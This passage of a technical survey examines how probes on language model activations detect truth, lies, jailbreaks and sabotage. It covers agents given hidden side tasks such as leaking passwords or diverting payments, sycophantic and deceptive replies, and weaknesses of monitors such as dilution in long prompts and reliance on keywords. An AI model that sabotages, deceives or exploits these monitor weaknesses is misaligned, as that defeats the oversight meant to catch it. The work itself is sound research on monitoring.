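*The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (Pimentel, Valvoda et al., 2022) proposes giving a probe the same form as the model component that would read the same activations. A model can use only what its components can extract, so the probe estimates an upper limit on what that component could use.

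They tested this on attention heads, the units that make up an attention module. A head gives each pair of words a score

$$\alpha_{ij} = (K r_i)^\top (Q r_j)$$

where $r_i$ and $r_j$ are the words' activations and $K$ and $Q$ are matrices of weights. It then converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1 for each word. Pimentel and colleagues built a probe of this form and trained its own $K$ and $Q$ to identify which words depend on each other grammatically. They estimated that an English sentence contains 31.2 bits of information about this structure on average.

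| Model | Best layer | Bits extracted | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 7 | 28.0 | 90% |
| ALBERT | 7 | 27.7 | 89% |
| RoBERTa | 9 | 25.5 | 82% |

The probe extracted much less from an untrained model of the same design, so training made the structure easier for attention heads to read. A more restricted probe, with $K$ and $Q$ forced to be equal, recovered at most 23 bits in English, which suggests that a probe weaker than a model component can underestimate what that component could use.

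The weakness of this approach is that a component may not extract everything it could. When Pimentel and colleagues used BERT's own attention weights in place of the trained ones, no head closely matched the grammatical structure. BERT might spread the information over several heads or not use it this way at all. The principle also does little to limit the probe if the component is powerful. An MLP can compute XOR, so a probe of the same form could detect every disagreement between $a$ and $b$ in a model that holds only those two values. This would show that the next MLP could make the comparison, but not that any part of the model had made it.

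### The choice that remains

Hewitt and colleagues treat the class of probes as a hypothesis about how a model stores information. In their view, researchers should choose the class for reasons independent of the measurement. Choosing linear probes, for example, means hypothesizing that a property corresponds to a direction in the activations.

Description length still depends on the choice of probe. Voita and Titov's results were stable across ten probe designs, but all ten were networks with one or two hidden layers. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) notes that the length of the online code depends on the learning algorithm and includes no explicit penalty for a complex model. Alice and Bob also agree on the probe's starting weights in advance, and the code length doesn't count them. If the probe is a pretrained language model that can already recognise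 contradictions, it may predict well after very few labels, and the code would then be short because of the probe's earlier training. The variational code has a similar problem. *Pareto Probing* points out that researchers can favour some probes through their choice of prior distribution over the weights.

Zhou and Srikumar tried to avoid trained classifiers after finding that the same classifier's accuracy could vary by about 8% between training runs. Their method groups examples with the same label into clusters that don't overlap with clusters of other labels. On a task with 17 parts of speech, it found 17 clusters in the activations of BERT's base version, one for each part of speech. It found 1,487 in the activations of RoBERTa's large version, where a linear classifier could not separate the labels perfectly. But the method still uses flat boundaries to define clusters, so it makes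 a geometric assumption much like that of a linear probe.

Even with a well-chosen class, a property can be easy to extract without the subject model having computed it. If the property is whether the document and the reply both say X, a model that holds only $a$ and $b$ would score well on both measures. When the four cases are equally common, a linear reader removes all 0.81 bits of uncertainty. It could also learn the rule from a few examples, so the description length would be short.

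## Whether a linear probe is safe from the problem

A linear probe can add facts together, for example to check whether the document and the reply both contain X, but it can't multiply them. Many researchers therefore trust a linear probe's success more than a larger probe's as evidence about the subject model. Whether that trust is justified depends partly on how language models store what they compute.

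### The linear representation hypothesis

According to the *linear representation hypothesis*, a model stores the properties of a text, called *features*, as directions in its activations. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, split this into two claims. Let $z_i(x)$ be the value of feature $i$ for text $x$, such as 1 if the text is about dogs and 0 if it isn't. *Linear representation* means that the activation is a sum of fixed vectors $a_i$, one for each feature:

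$$f(x) = \sum_i z_i(x)\, a_i$$

*Linear accessibility* means that for each feature there is a linear probe $b_i$ that recovers its value with an error below some small $\epsilon$:

$$|b_i \cdot f(x) - z_i(x)| < \epsilon$$

The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because a linear probe can fail to find a feature that the model stores as a direction. Putting the two formulas together gives $b_i \cdot f(x) = \sum_j z_j(x)\,(b_i \cdot a_j)$, so the probe also responds to every other feature whose vector isn't at right angles to $b_i$. If a model stores more features than there are numbers in its activations, some of this interference is unavoidable, though it stays small as long as few features are active at once. Classical results show that if at most $k$ of $m$ features are active in any text, a nonlinear reader can recover them all from about $k \log(m/k)$ numbers. Garg and colleagues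 prove that linear probes need nearly $k^2$ times a similar logarithm.

Other researchers define the hypothesis differently. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes three versions from work by Park and colleagues: a concept corresponds to a shared subspace, a linear probe can measure it, or adding a vector can change it. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that there is a family of hypotheses. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues, 2025) finds much stronger support for a weak version, in which some features are linear, than for a strong one, in which all are.

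None of these versions requires the model to have computed the feature. Garg and colleagues define a feature as a function of the text alone, so a feature can exist without any language model.

### The argument for linear probes

The usual argument for trusting linear probes has three steps:

1. The later parts of a model read activations through linear maps.
2. Anything the model uses must therefore be linearly available.
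3. A property that a linear probe can read is therefore one that the model represents.

The first step is accurate, apart from the rescaling of activations between layers. Attention modules and MLPs both begin by multiplying the activations by matrices of weights.

The second step holds only for what a component can use immediately. Elhage and colleagues, in a passage that Garg and colleagues quote, make this narrower claim: a neuron in the next layer can select a linearly represented feature, but the model couldn't do the same with a nonlinear one in a single step. It could still do so in two. For example, a pair of neurons can compute the disagreement between $a$ and $b$:

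$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$$

The model can then act on the disagreement, although no linear probe could have found it in the activations these neurons take as input. An attention head can also compare two tokens, because its score multiplies numbers from one token by numbers from the other, so neither token's activation has to contain the result beforehand.

The third step gets the logic backwards. Even if everything the model uses is linearly available, there may be other linearly available information that it doesn't use. Yet *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* finds that a substantial share of the literature uses the hypothesis mainly as an assumption to justify linear tools such as probes.

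### XORs that serve no obvious purpose

*What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, reports that linear probes can read XORs that a language model has no evident reason to compute. XOR looks like the case where a linear probe should be safest, since it can't compute one from two separate facts. The experiment used true and false statements about the locations of cities, half of them containing "not", with "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of each. From the activations of LLaMA-2-13B at the final full stop, linear probes could tell almost perfectly whether a statement began with "Alice" or contained "not", but not both.

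The author had expected the opposite result. When they shuffled the model's weights, the probe did no better than 75%, the most a linear probe can reach from the two facts alone. So the effect seems to depend on what the model learned in training. It may not be universal. One commenter tried a similar test with Amazon reviews on another model and reported preliminary accuracies above 90% for each fact but at most 75% for their XOR.

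The discussion produced several explanations for why a linear probe can detect the XOR of two features. The simplest is that the activations contain the product $ab$, which makes the XOR, $a + b - 2ab$, a linear function of the activations. A model might well compute this product for other purposes. If $a$ means that a person's first name is Michael and $b$ that the last name is Jordan, then $ab$ identifies Michael Jordan, and a linear probe can combine the three to detect people with exactly one of the two names. For unrelated facts such as "Alice" and "not", the author thought the probe most likely adds up many features that each correlate slightly with the product. A commenter instead suggested interference, where the model represents $a$ slightly differently when $b$ is also present. A probe can use that difference if it is systematic. The model may also compute XORs with "not" because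 they are useful, since negation reverses the meaning of so much else.

A linear probe can't have multiplied the two facts, so the subject model's layers must have combined them. But they may have done so as a side effect, and the probe may have assembled the result from scattered traces that the model never uses as a single signal. A linear probe could therefore detect that a reply contradicts a document even if the model didn't use the comparison.

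Unwanted XORs could also make probes fail on new data. Suppose a researcher trains a probe for $a$ on texts in which $b$ is always 0. On these texts, the XOR of $a$ and $b$ always equals $a$, so both predict the label equally well, and the probe gives them equal weight if they are equally prominent. On texts in which $b$ is 1, the XOR equals $1 - a$, so the score is $a + (1 - a)$. This is always 1, so the probe does no better than chance.

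Real probes often do better than this. In the post, a truth probe trained on Alice's statements also worked on Bob's, probably because XORs are less prominent than the facts they combine. Suppose activations vary half as much along the XOR direction as along the direction for $a$. A simple probe that weights each direction by the difference between the class averages then computes the score $a + \tfrac{1}{4}(a \oplus b)$, where $\oplus$ is XOR. When $b$ is 1, the score is 1 if $a$ is 1 and 0.25 if $a$ is 0, so the probe still separates the classes.

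### Circles and board games

A model can also use a property that it doesn't represent as a single direction. When a model answers questions such as what day comes two days after Monday, its activations for the seven days form a circle. Moving an activation around the circle changes the answer predictably, so the model evidently uses the circle.

A linear probe can still recognise any one day, because each point on a circle is furthest out in its own direction. But it would do poorly at predicting a number from 1 for Monday to 7 for Sunday, because Monday and Sunday are next to each other on the circle but at opposite ends of that scale. A nonlinear probe could recover the number, and a linear probe could do as well if it were trained to predict the day's two coordinates on the circle instead.

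Responding to work by Engels and colleagues on such multidimensional features, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) argues that "linear" should mean that features combine by addition and that scaling a feature changes its intensity, not that each feature is one-dimensional. On this definition, a circle can be a linear representation, and any fixed meaning on it still corresponds to a direction.

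Othello-GPT, the board-game model, shows that a linear probe's success can depend on which concept it is trained to read. Kenneth Li and colleagues could recover whether each square was black, white or empty only with a nonlinear probe. Nanda and colleagues then relabelled the discs as "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, and linear probes succeeded. Since a disc's colour is an XOR of its owner and whose turn it is, the nonlinear probe had been converting the model's representation of ownership into colour.

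Redefining the concept can therefore replace added capacity. The conversion still happens, but in the labels, where everyone can see it, instead of inside the probe. An auditor could treat lies similarly. Instead of training a large probe to detect that a reply contradicts the model's belief, the auditor could train one linear probe for the belief and another for what the reply asserts, then compare their outputs. The comparison would clearly be the auditor's work, and the auditor would need to attribute only the belief to the model. But the auditor has to guess which concepts the model uses, and a linear probe may fail only because that guess was wrong.

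### Truth and the word "not"

Marks and Tegmark reported a "truth direction" that separates true from false statements. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, cites it as evidence for the linear representation hypothesis because a linear probe worked across many topics. Levinstein and Herrmann had found that probes trained on plain statements fail on negated ones. Bürger and colleagues later proposed, as an explanation, that truth occupies two directions.

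Let $\tau$ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let $p$ be 1 for a plain statement and −1 for one with "not". Along the general truth direction, the activation varies with $\tau$. Along the other direction, it varies with $\tau p$, which is the truth of the sentence with the "not" taken out. If these directions are at right angles and have strengths $g$ and $q$, a simple probe trained only on plain statements gives the score

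$$s = \tau\,(g^2 + p\,q^2)$$

On negated statements this becomes $\tau(g^2 - q^2)$. The probe classifies these statements correctly if the general direction is stronger, can't tell true from false if the two directions are equally strong, and gets the labels backwards if the other direction is stronger.

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found all of these conditions at different depths of a single model, Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 7 of 32, the general direction explained about 10% of the variation related to truth and the other direction about 38%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 33%. By the middle layers, the general direction dominated.

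The probes behaved much as the formula predicts. From layer 4 onward, a probe trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" was almost perfect on new statements of the same kind. But it ranked negated statements almost exactly backwards between layers 4 and 10, and ranked them correctly only in the middle layers. The early layers seem to register whether the city and the country belong together, and later layers seem to combine this with "not". Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two directions at layer 12 reflect a stage in the model's processing, not a permanent feature of how it represents truth.

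### What a layer profile shows

A *layer profile* is the score of the same kind of probe at every layer. In the XOR example, suppose a model keeps $a$ and $b$ throughout and writes their disagreement $d$ into its activations at layer 20. The AUROC for detecting disagreements would be as follows:

| Layer | Activations hold | Linear probe | Quadratic probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $a$ and $b$ | 0.50 | 1.00 |
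| 15 | $a$ and $b$ | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 20 | $a$, $b$ and $d$ | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25 | $a$, $b$ and $d$ | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The linear probe begins to succeed at the layer where the model makes the comparison, while the quadratic probe succeeds at earlier layers because it makes the comparison itself. A large gap between the two probes' scores that closes at some layer is therefore better evidence that the subject model does the computation than a high score from either probe alone.

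Poulis and colleagues compared layer-by-layer profiles of probe accuracy for tasks of different difficulty. In the early to middle layers, linear probes classified single facts, negated facts and pairs of facts as true or false almost perfectly. The probes reached their best scores much later for arithmetic such as "37 + 15 = 52" and for claims about how many of five cities are in a given country, as one would expect if the model had to work out intermediate results first. The profile for counting among only two cities resembled that for simple facts. The researchers suggest that in this case the model checks each city without counting.

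Profiles can mislead in several ways. The truth probe at layer 4 succeeded on new plain statements, but the negated statements showed that it wasn't yet reading truth, so the test examples need to break the obvious correlations. A probe at a single token may also improve because attention has just brought the relevant facts to that token, even if the model hasn't compared them. Alain and Bengio's probes improved across untrained layers, so a rising profile needs to be compared with the profile of an untrained network.

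Poulis and colleagues also found that when they put the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the truth directions for simple facts were almost at right angles to those found without it. At layer 25, probes trained on one-step arithmetic transferred perfectly to simple facts with the question, and with an average AUROC of 0.96 without it. The concern that a question changes what a probe reads therefore applies to layer profiles too.

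### How many directions deception takes

Truth probes are only a partial guide to deception, and deception may have no single direction either. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) studied probes trained on pairs of examples with the same factual statement, where one example follows an instruction to be honest and the other an instruction to deceive. The probe learns to tell which instruction the model received. The researchers left out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe couldn't simply learn whether the statement was true.

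They trained 2,000 such probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of instructions, the factual statements, the tokens and the layer. The choice of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, the layer for 2.7%, the statements for 2.5% and the tokens for 0.6%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions accounted for 71.0%. These shares depend on how widely the researchers varied each factor. They tried only layers 20, 25 and 31 of Gemma's 42, so the figures don't show that the layer hardly matters in general.

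They then wrote instructions for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and white lies, and tested the probes on ten sets of deceptive and honest replies.

| Instructions used to train the probe | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Generic: pretend to be honest or deceptive | 0.689 |
| The best single pair, chosen on separate examples | 0.721 |
| The best of the 16 kinds for each test set | 0.797 |

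Matching the probe to the kind of deception gave a gain of 0.108, compared with 0.032 for the best single probe. The larger figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers picked each winning probe after seeing the results. When they picked the winner using half of a test set, it also came first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. On artificial examples of each kind of deception, the matching probe beat the generic one in 12 of 16 cases but ranked among the top three in only 8. The 16 probes also fell into four groups with similar scores, so deception in this model may involve several directions but probably not 16.

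Natarajan and colleagues take the importance of the instructions as a sign that the probes detect an intent to deceive. The training design can't establish this, because a probe could also do well in training by recognising the instruction itself. Their generic probe flagged a truthful answer from a model told to protect Boeing's reputation, which suggests the probe was reacting partly to the assigned role.

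*Rift* (2026) reports evidence of a more unified representation. A probe trained on English lies detected lies in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German with an AUROC of 1.000. A detector built on one model family also worked on two others after the researchers described each model's activations by their similarity to 48 neutral prompts. But the models were small, with at most 3.8 billion parameters. All of the lies also followed instructions to lie, so a shared representation of those instructions could produce the same results.

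Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that both views are partly right, and that general and specialised directions coexist. In Llama 3.3 70B, linear probes trained on one of five kinds of truth, such as facts, logic or events in fiction, transferred well to the others. But they did little better than chance on sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to agree with the user (AUROC of about 0.55). A linear probe trained on all the kinds together did well on every one.

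That last result is possible even if the model has no general concept of lying. Suppose its activations hold separate signals $d_1, \dots, d_n$, each of which is 1 for one kind of lie and 0 otherwise. The linear rule $d_1 + \dots + d_n > 0.5$ then detects every kind, although only the probe groups them. Ying and colleagues suggest something similar, partly because adding their general direction to a smaller model's activations made its answers slightly less accurate, while most of the specialised directions improved accuracy.

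Some of the sycophantic lies may also not be lies. To produce them, the researchers recorded the model's answer to a science question, then asked again on behalf of a user who claimed relevant expertise and preferred a different answer. A model that changes its answer may be hiding what it believes, or the user may have persuaded it. If it was persuaded, a truth probe should not react, and a probe trained on these examples might be detecting deference. Training that turns a raw language model into a chat assistant seems to make sycophantic answers harder for truth probes to detect. Factual and other truth probes reached an AUROC of 0.74 on these answers in the raw version of Llama 70B but only 0.62 in the chat version.

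## What extra capacity adds to detection

Monitors more powerful than a linear probe often combine a wider input span, a more flexible formula and better training data, so when one scores higher, it is hard to tell which difference caused it.

### Choosing which tokens count

A monitor that reads a whole prompt has at least one activation per token and must reduce them all to one score. The simplest method applies a linear probe to every token and averages the results. An *attention probe* learns which tokens deserve more weight. In the version that Kramár and colleagues tested for Gemini, a small network turns the activation at token $j$ into a vector $y_j$, and each of $H$ heads then takes a weighted average:

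$$s = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \frac{\sum_j e^{q_h \cdot y_j}\,(v_h \cdot y_j)}{\sum_j e^{q_h \cdot y_j}}$$

The learned vector $q_h$ decides how much a token counts, and $v_h$ decides what it adds to the score.

In a very long prompt, a short harmful passage can have little effect on this average. Suppose one harmful token has a weight of 150 and every other token has a weight of 1. The harmful token gets 13% of the total weight in a 1,000-token prompt, but less than 0.02% in a 900,000-token prompt, which is about the length of the team's long test prompts.

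The team's *MultiMax* probe avoids this by taking the highest value of $v_h \cdot y_j$ in each head instead of the average. But a longer prompt gives harmless tokens more chances to score high. A *rolling attention probe* compromises by taking the weighted average within each stretch of ten tokens and keeping the highest result. The table compares these designs on requests for help with cyberattacks. The weighted error covers nine test sets and counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

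| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.35% |
| Rolling attention probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

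Training the attention probe on long prompts fixed most of its misses without changing its formula or the tokens it reads, but took 22 times as much compute. The rolling probe's design brought nearly the same improvement with training on short prompts only. The rolling probe and both versions of the attention probe missed between 8.6% and 10.0% of short attacks, so the redesign mainly helped the probe find the relevant passage in long prompts. For attribution, this capacity is less of a concern than the ability to combine facts.

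The way a probe pools its token scores can matter even when the probe is linear. The linear probe that averaged its scores missed 70% of short attacks disguised with known *jailbreaks*, which are tricks for getting around a model's safeguards. A linear probe that used the peak of a running average missed 3% of them, but it flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

### Multiplying features

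*Beyond Linear Probes* builds a more flexible classifier in stages. It starts with an ordinary linear probe on a prompt's average activation. The researchers freeze the probe, train quadratic terms to correct its mistakes, freeze those too, and continue up to fifth powers. In use, the classifier evaluates higher terms only when the lower ones leave the result unclear. On Gemma 3 27B, this often worked about as well as evaluating every term, with little more computation than the linear probe needs.

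The table shows how many F1 points the full classifier gained over the linear probe in detecting harmful prompts. F1 runs from 0 to 100, and both missed cases and false alarms lower the score. The validation prompts came from the same collection as the training prompts, and the test prompts came from the dataset's separate test set.

| Subject model | Gain on validation prompts | Gain on test prompts |
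|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.51 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3 30B | 1.85 | 0.04 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.76 | 1.35 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.08 | 1.24 |

These gains are small, and on Qwen3 they almost disappeared on the test prompts. Two-layer networks of similar size did slightly worse than the polynomial classifier on all four models. For this task, a linear probe on the average activation already achieves most of the detection performance that a more flexible one can.

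The polynomial form also helps with attribution because it shows some of the computation the probe does itself. The score is a sum, so a researcher can calculate how much each product of two neurons contributed. For the prompt "Provide me instructions for making a nuclear bomb", the linear and quadratic terms gave a score of 18.11, and the most influential pairs of neurons added about 0.005 each. If a classification depended heavily on such products, the probe itself would have combined that information.

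### Reading several layers together

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a linear probe that reads every layer of Claude Sonnet 4, with the layers' activations joined into one long vector. Anthropic built it to catch jailbreaks aimed at information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from people trying to break the safeguards, roughly 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the all-layer probe, and more succeeded when it read fewer layers. The probe is still linear when it reads more layers, so the improvement can't come from multiplying features together.

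The training method also affected detection. Each exchange has a single label, but a harmful exchange often begins harmlessly. If a harmful and a harmless exchange share an opening, ordinary training pushes the probe towards a probability of 0.5 there. The team instead averaged scores over 16 consecutive tokens and, in training, gave most weight to the places where the probe was most confident of harm. Removing either change let more attacks through.

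The *EFC* probe (early-fusion covariance) in the work of Hollinsworth and colleagues reads several layers and also multiplies features. At each token $t$, it joins the activations of six layers and reduces them to a vector $g_t$ of 64 numbers. It then computes how these numbers vary together across the $n$ tokens it reads:

$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t}(g_t - \bar g)(g_t - \bar g)^\top$$

Here $\bar g$ is the average of the vectors. The probe rescales this matrix, extracts 256 features from it, and passes them to a linear classifier along with 64 averages from a separate projection. The order of the tokens does not affect the output.

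Such a probe can solve the XOR problem even if the two facts are encoded at different tokens. Suppose one number in $g_t$ equals $a$ at one token, another equals $b$ at a different token, and both are 0 elsewhere. Their covariance is $-ab/n^2$, which is zero unless both facts hold. The averages supply $a$ and $b$, so the classifier has every term in $a + b - 2ab$. It can therefore detect a disagreement that the subject model never computed.

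The *axial* probe, the small transformer that scored the Bird Labs denials, can carry out an inference in several steps. It shrinks each activation to 256 numbers and arranges the shrunken activations in a grid of tokens and layers. Four blocks then process the grid in turn, and each can build on the results of the one before. Within a block, attention first passes information from earlier tokens to later ones, then mixes the layers at each token.

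A developer can copy the final layers of the subject model and retrain them as a classifier instead of adding a new network. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues retrained a Claude 3 model's final layer on about 70,000 prompts, half of them attempts to get information about biological weapons. The retrained layer performed about as well as a separate classifier that takes a quarter as much compute to run as the subject model. Retraining the last 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers did not clearly improve performance further, so one layer was apparently enough for this task, at least with that much data.

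### Sabotage by AI agents

Hollinsworth and colleagues made the most direct comparison of simple and complex probes, testing four designs on AI agents that use software tools. A user gave each agent an ordinary task. In half of the runs on one benchmark, SHADE-Arena, the system prompt also gave the agent a hidden side task. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to repay friends for a trip to Cabo, and the agent also schedules a 5,000 payment, labeled as resort fees, to another account. A second benchmark, BashArena, combines system administration with side tasks such as disabling a firewall or leaking passwords.

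A language model judged at which step the agent first worked on the side task. Every step from then on counted as sabotage, while earlier steps and all steps of honest runs counted as harmless. After each step, the researchers appended a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for "No." and "Yes.", as with the Bird Labs denials. They had trained the probes only on their 163,016 transcripts of contextual falsehoods and honest replies, and applied them unchanged to the agents.

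The linear probe and the two-layer network each read a single token, using a separate probe for each of six layers and averaging the six scores. The EFC and axial probes read all six layers together, at every token of the appended question and reply. On SHADE-Arena, the four designs were within 0.05 AUROC of each other on the larger subject models, except on Kimi K3, where they differed by more. The table shows that difference and the share of sabotage steps each probe caught at a 1% false-positive rate on Kimi K3 and Nemotron-3 Ultra, another large open model.

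| Probe | Parameters (Kimi K3) | AUROC (Kimi K3) | Steps caught (Kimi K3) | Steps caught (Nemotron-3 Ultra) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 43,014 | 0.89 | 16.4% | 45.6% |
| Two-layer network | 11.0 million | 0.94 | 30.5% | 39.2% |
| EFC | 5.5 million | 0.98 | 64.5% | 29.1% |
| Axial | 8.1 million | 0.98 | 61.2% | 29.9% |

On Kimi K3, the EFC probe beat a network with twice as many parameters, so size doesn't explain the results. The linear probe and the two-layer network read the same activations, so the difference of 0.05 between them comes from the network's more flexible formula. The further gain of 0.04 is harder to interpret because the EFC and axial probes have a different formula and a wider input. A linear probe that read the same tokens and layers would have helped separate the two effects, but the study didn't include one. The researchers had also tuned the training settings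 on a different model, Qwen3.5-397B, and those settings suited the two-layer network on Kimi K3 relatively poorly.

On held-out transcripts of the kind used for training, with Qwen3.5-397B as the subject model, the EFC and axial probes reached AUROCs of 0.997 and 0.998, while the single-layer linear probes averaged 0.925. The difference between designs was much smaller when the same model acted as an agent. On Nemotron-3 Ultra, the order was reversed and the linear probe caught the most sabotage, so an advantage on familiar data does not guarantee an advantage on a new task.

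An AUROC of 0.98 could mean either that Kimi K3's activations represented its sabotage in a form spread over several tokens and layers, or that the richer probes compared the model's instructions with its actions.

### Comparison with text monitors

Hollinsworth and colleagues also had language models read the agents' actions and rate how suspicious each step was. The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena and 0.980 on BashArena, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best text monitors. The differences were much larger at a 1% false-positive rate. On the same BashArena steps, the EFC probe caught 73% of the sabotage by Qwen3.5-397B, while Claude Haiku 5.5 caught 35%. For sabotage by Kimi K3, the figures were 92% and 48%.

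Some text monitors were at a disadvantage because their providers' safety filters blocked requests. On SHADE-Arena, Claude Opus 5.5 refused to rate about half of Qwen's sabotage steps and about 5% of the harmless ones. Refusals counted as the highest level of suspicion, so its false-positive rate could not get down to 1%. GPT-6.1 Sol had few requests blocked on SHADE-Arena. On Kimi K3's steps there, it slightly outperformed the best probe, EFC, catching 65.1% of sabotage steps to EFC's 64.5%.

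The text monitors also had less information than the probes. They saw neither the agent's reasoning nor its system prompt, which described the side task. The agent processed that prompt before the tokens that the probes read, so its activations could encode the instruction. This may explain part of the probes' lead.

Detecting the instruction would not have been enough, however. In the SHADE-Arena runs of Qwen3.5-397B, 5,875 of the 16,896 harmless steps came from sabotage runs in which the agent had not yet started on the side task. A detector that recognised only the instruction would score these steps as high as the sabotage itself. It would rank sabotage correctly against the other 11,021 harmless steps and tie on the rest, for an AUROC of

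$$\frac{11{,}021 + 0.5 \times 5{,}875}{16{,}896} \approx 0.83$$

The best probes did far better, so they must also have responded to what the agent had done. The subject model may have connected the instruction with the action when it processed the question, or the probe may have done so.

### Training data

To measure the effect of more data, Hollinsworth and colleagues trained each design on between 3,000 and about 153,000 transcripts. Going from 39,000 to the full set raised the AUROC of every design on each of the three largest subject models, usually by no more than 0.01. On Kimi K3, the two-layer network improved by 0.175, while the linear probe improved by only 0.007. The network's more flexible formula therefore helped little on that model until it had enough examples.

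Adding variety without adding examples made little difference. With 39,000 transcripts, drawing them from all 28 data families instead of 14 changed the average AUROC by at most 0.005. Most families use a similar format, in which a question follows an earlier answer, so the experiment may understate the value of more varied lies.

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, show how badly a probe can do when it is tested on different kinds of lies from those it was trained on. They trained probes on Mistral Small 3.1, a 24-billion-parameter model, using an existing training set for lie detectors and 1,000 more examples from a dataset of deceptive chats. They then tested the probes on four other kinds of lies, including ones where the model denies knowing a user's gender or falsely claims not to know how to do something hazardous.

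The table gives the average AUROC over the four test sets and two layers. For the two probes in the lower rows, the researchers appended the question "Was your last response deceptive?" with the answer "No" and read the final token.

| Probe | Activations | Training data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (logistic) | Reply, averaged | Other lies | 0.47 |
| Quadratic | Reply, averaged | Other lies | 0.42 |
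| Linear (logistic) | Follow-up answer | Other lies | 0.41 |
| Linear (logistic) | Follow-up answer | Half of the same test set | 0.93 |

The last two probes have the same formula and read the same kind of activation, so the difference between 0.41 and 0.93 comes from the training data. For each test set, some linear rule separated most of its lies from its honest replies, but training on the other lies didn't produce that rule. A quadratic probe couldn't solve this problem. It can express every linear rule by setting the weights on its products to zero, but its training examples didn't favor the right one.

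Most of the probes trained on other lies had AUROCs between 0.12 and 0.19 on the false denials of hazardous knowledge. The linear probe on the reply scored 0.14 at the earlier layer. Reversing its output would have given 0.86, so it largely separated the two groups but with the labels swapped. Moustafa and colleagues suggest that ordinary fabrications and denials made under safety pressure have opposite effects along the direction the probe learned.

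The score of 0.93 is an optimistic upper bound, because a probe trained on half of a test set can learn cues that occur only in that set. This probe scored 1.00 on two of the four sets. Its results show that the groups can be separated within each set, but not that the model represents lying the same way across sets. The ranking of the formulas also varied between models. On Gemma 2 27B, the quadratic probe beat the linear one by about 0.05 on average, but both scored close to chance. The probe trained within each set reached only 0.77 on that model.

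A monitor may be limited by how many suitable examples it needs to learn a rule, even when its formula could easily express that rule.

### Cost and combined systems

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues estimate that a linear probe on all layers of a model like Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. In the earlier Anthropic study, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that a linear probe with a running average performed between separate classifiers that used about 2% and 9% as much compute as the subject model. A probe that averaged over the whole prompt did worse than a classifier that used 0.6%. Nobody had tried to attack these detectors directly, so the study doesn't show how well they would withstand an attacker who knew about them.

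Anthropic's later system uses a probe to screen all traffic and a fine-tuned language model to check what the probe flags. The probe flags about 5.5% of exchanges, and the final decision combines both scores. The table compares this system with three earlier versions. A serious break is a jailbreak that got harmful detail on more than five of eight test questions.

| System | Computing cost | Serious breaks found | Real traffic refused |
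|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The cost saving is clear, but the last three systems can't be ranked reliably by security because they had too few serious breaks and protected different versions of Claude.

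Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that averaging the scores of the probe and a small external classifier stopped more attacks than averaging the scores of two external classifiers. The probe's scores also agreed less with the external classifiers' scores than those two sets of scores did with each other. The researchers conclude that the probe uses signals that complement those the external classifiers use. Such signals could come from the subject model's own assessment of the request. But both external classifiers were fine-tuned language models that read text, so a very different kind of detector, such as a probe, might make different mistakes even if it had learned nothing from the subject model beyond what was in the text.

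## Reading the model or reading its text

The transcript alone is often enough to reveal a lie. A system prompt may tell the model to deceive, the model's written reasoning may contain the plan, or a tool's output may contradict the final report. Activations can encode all of this evidence, so a probe can succeed without detecting anything that is absent from the transcript.

In the crudest cases, the probe reacts to particular words. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes probes for harmful intent that rely mainly on keywords. They can miss harmful exchanges that use other words, and they flag harmless ones that use the same words, such as a discussion of game strategy. *The Illusion of Intent* reports that the AUROC of probes for malicious requests fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 when highly predictive words were removed. A score so far below 0.5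 means that the remaining text still separated the two groups, but the probe ranked them in reverse.

### What the transcript can reveal

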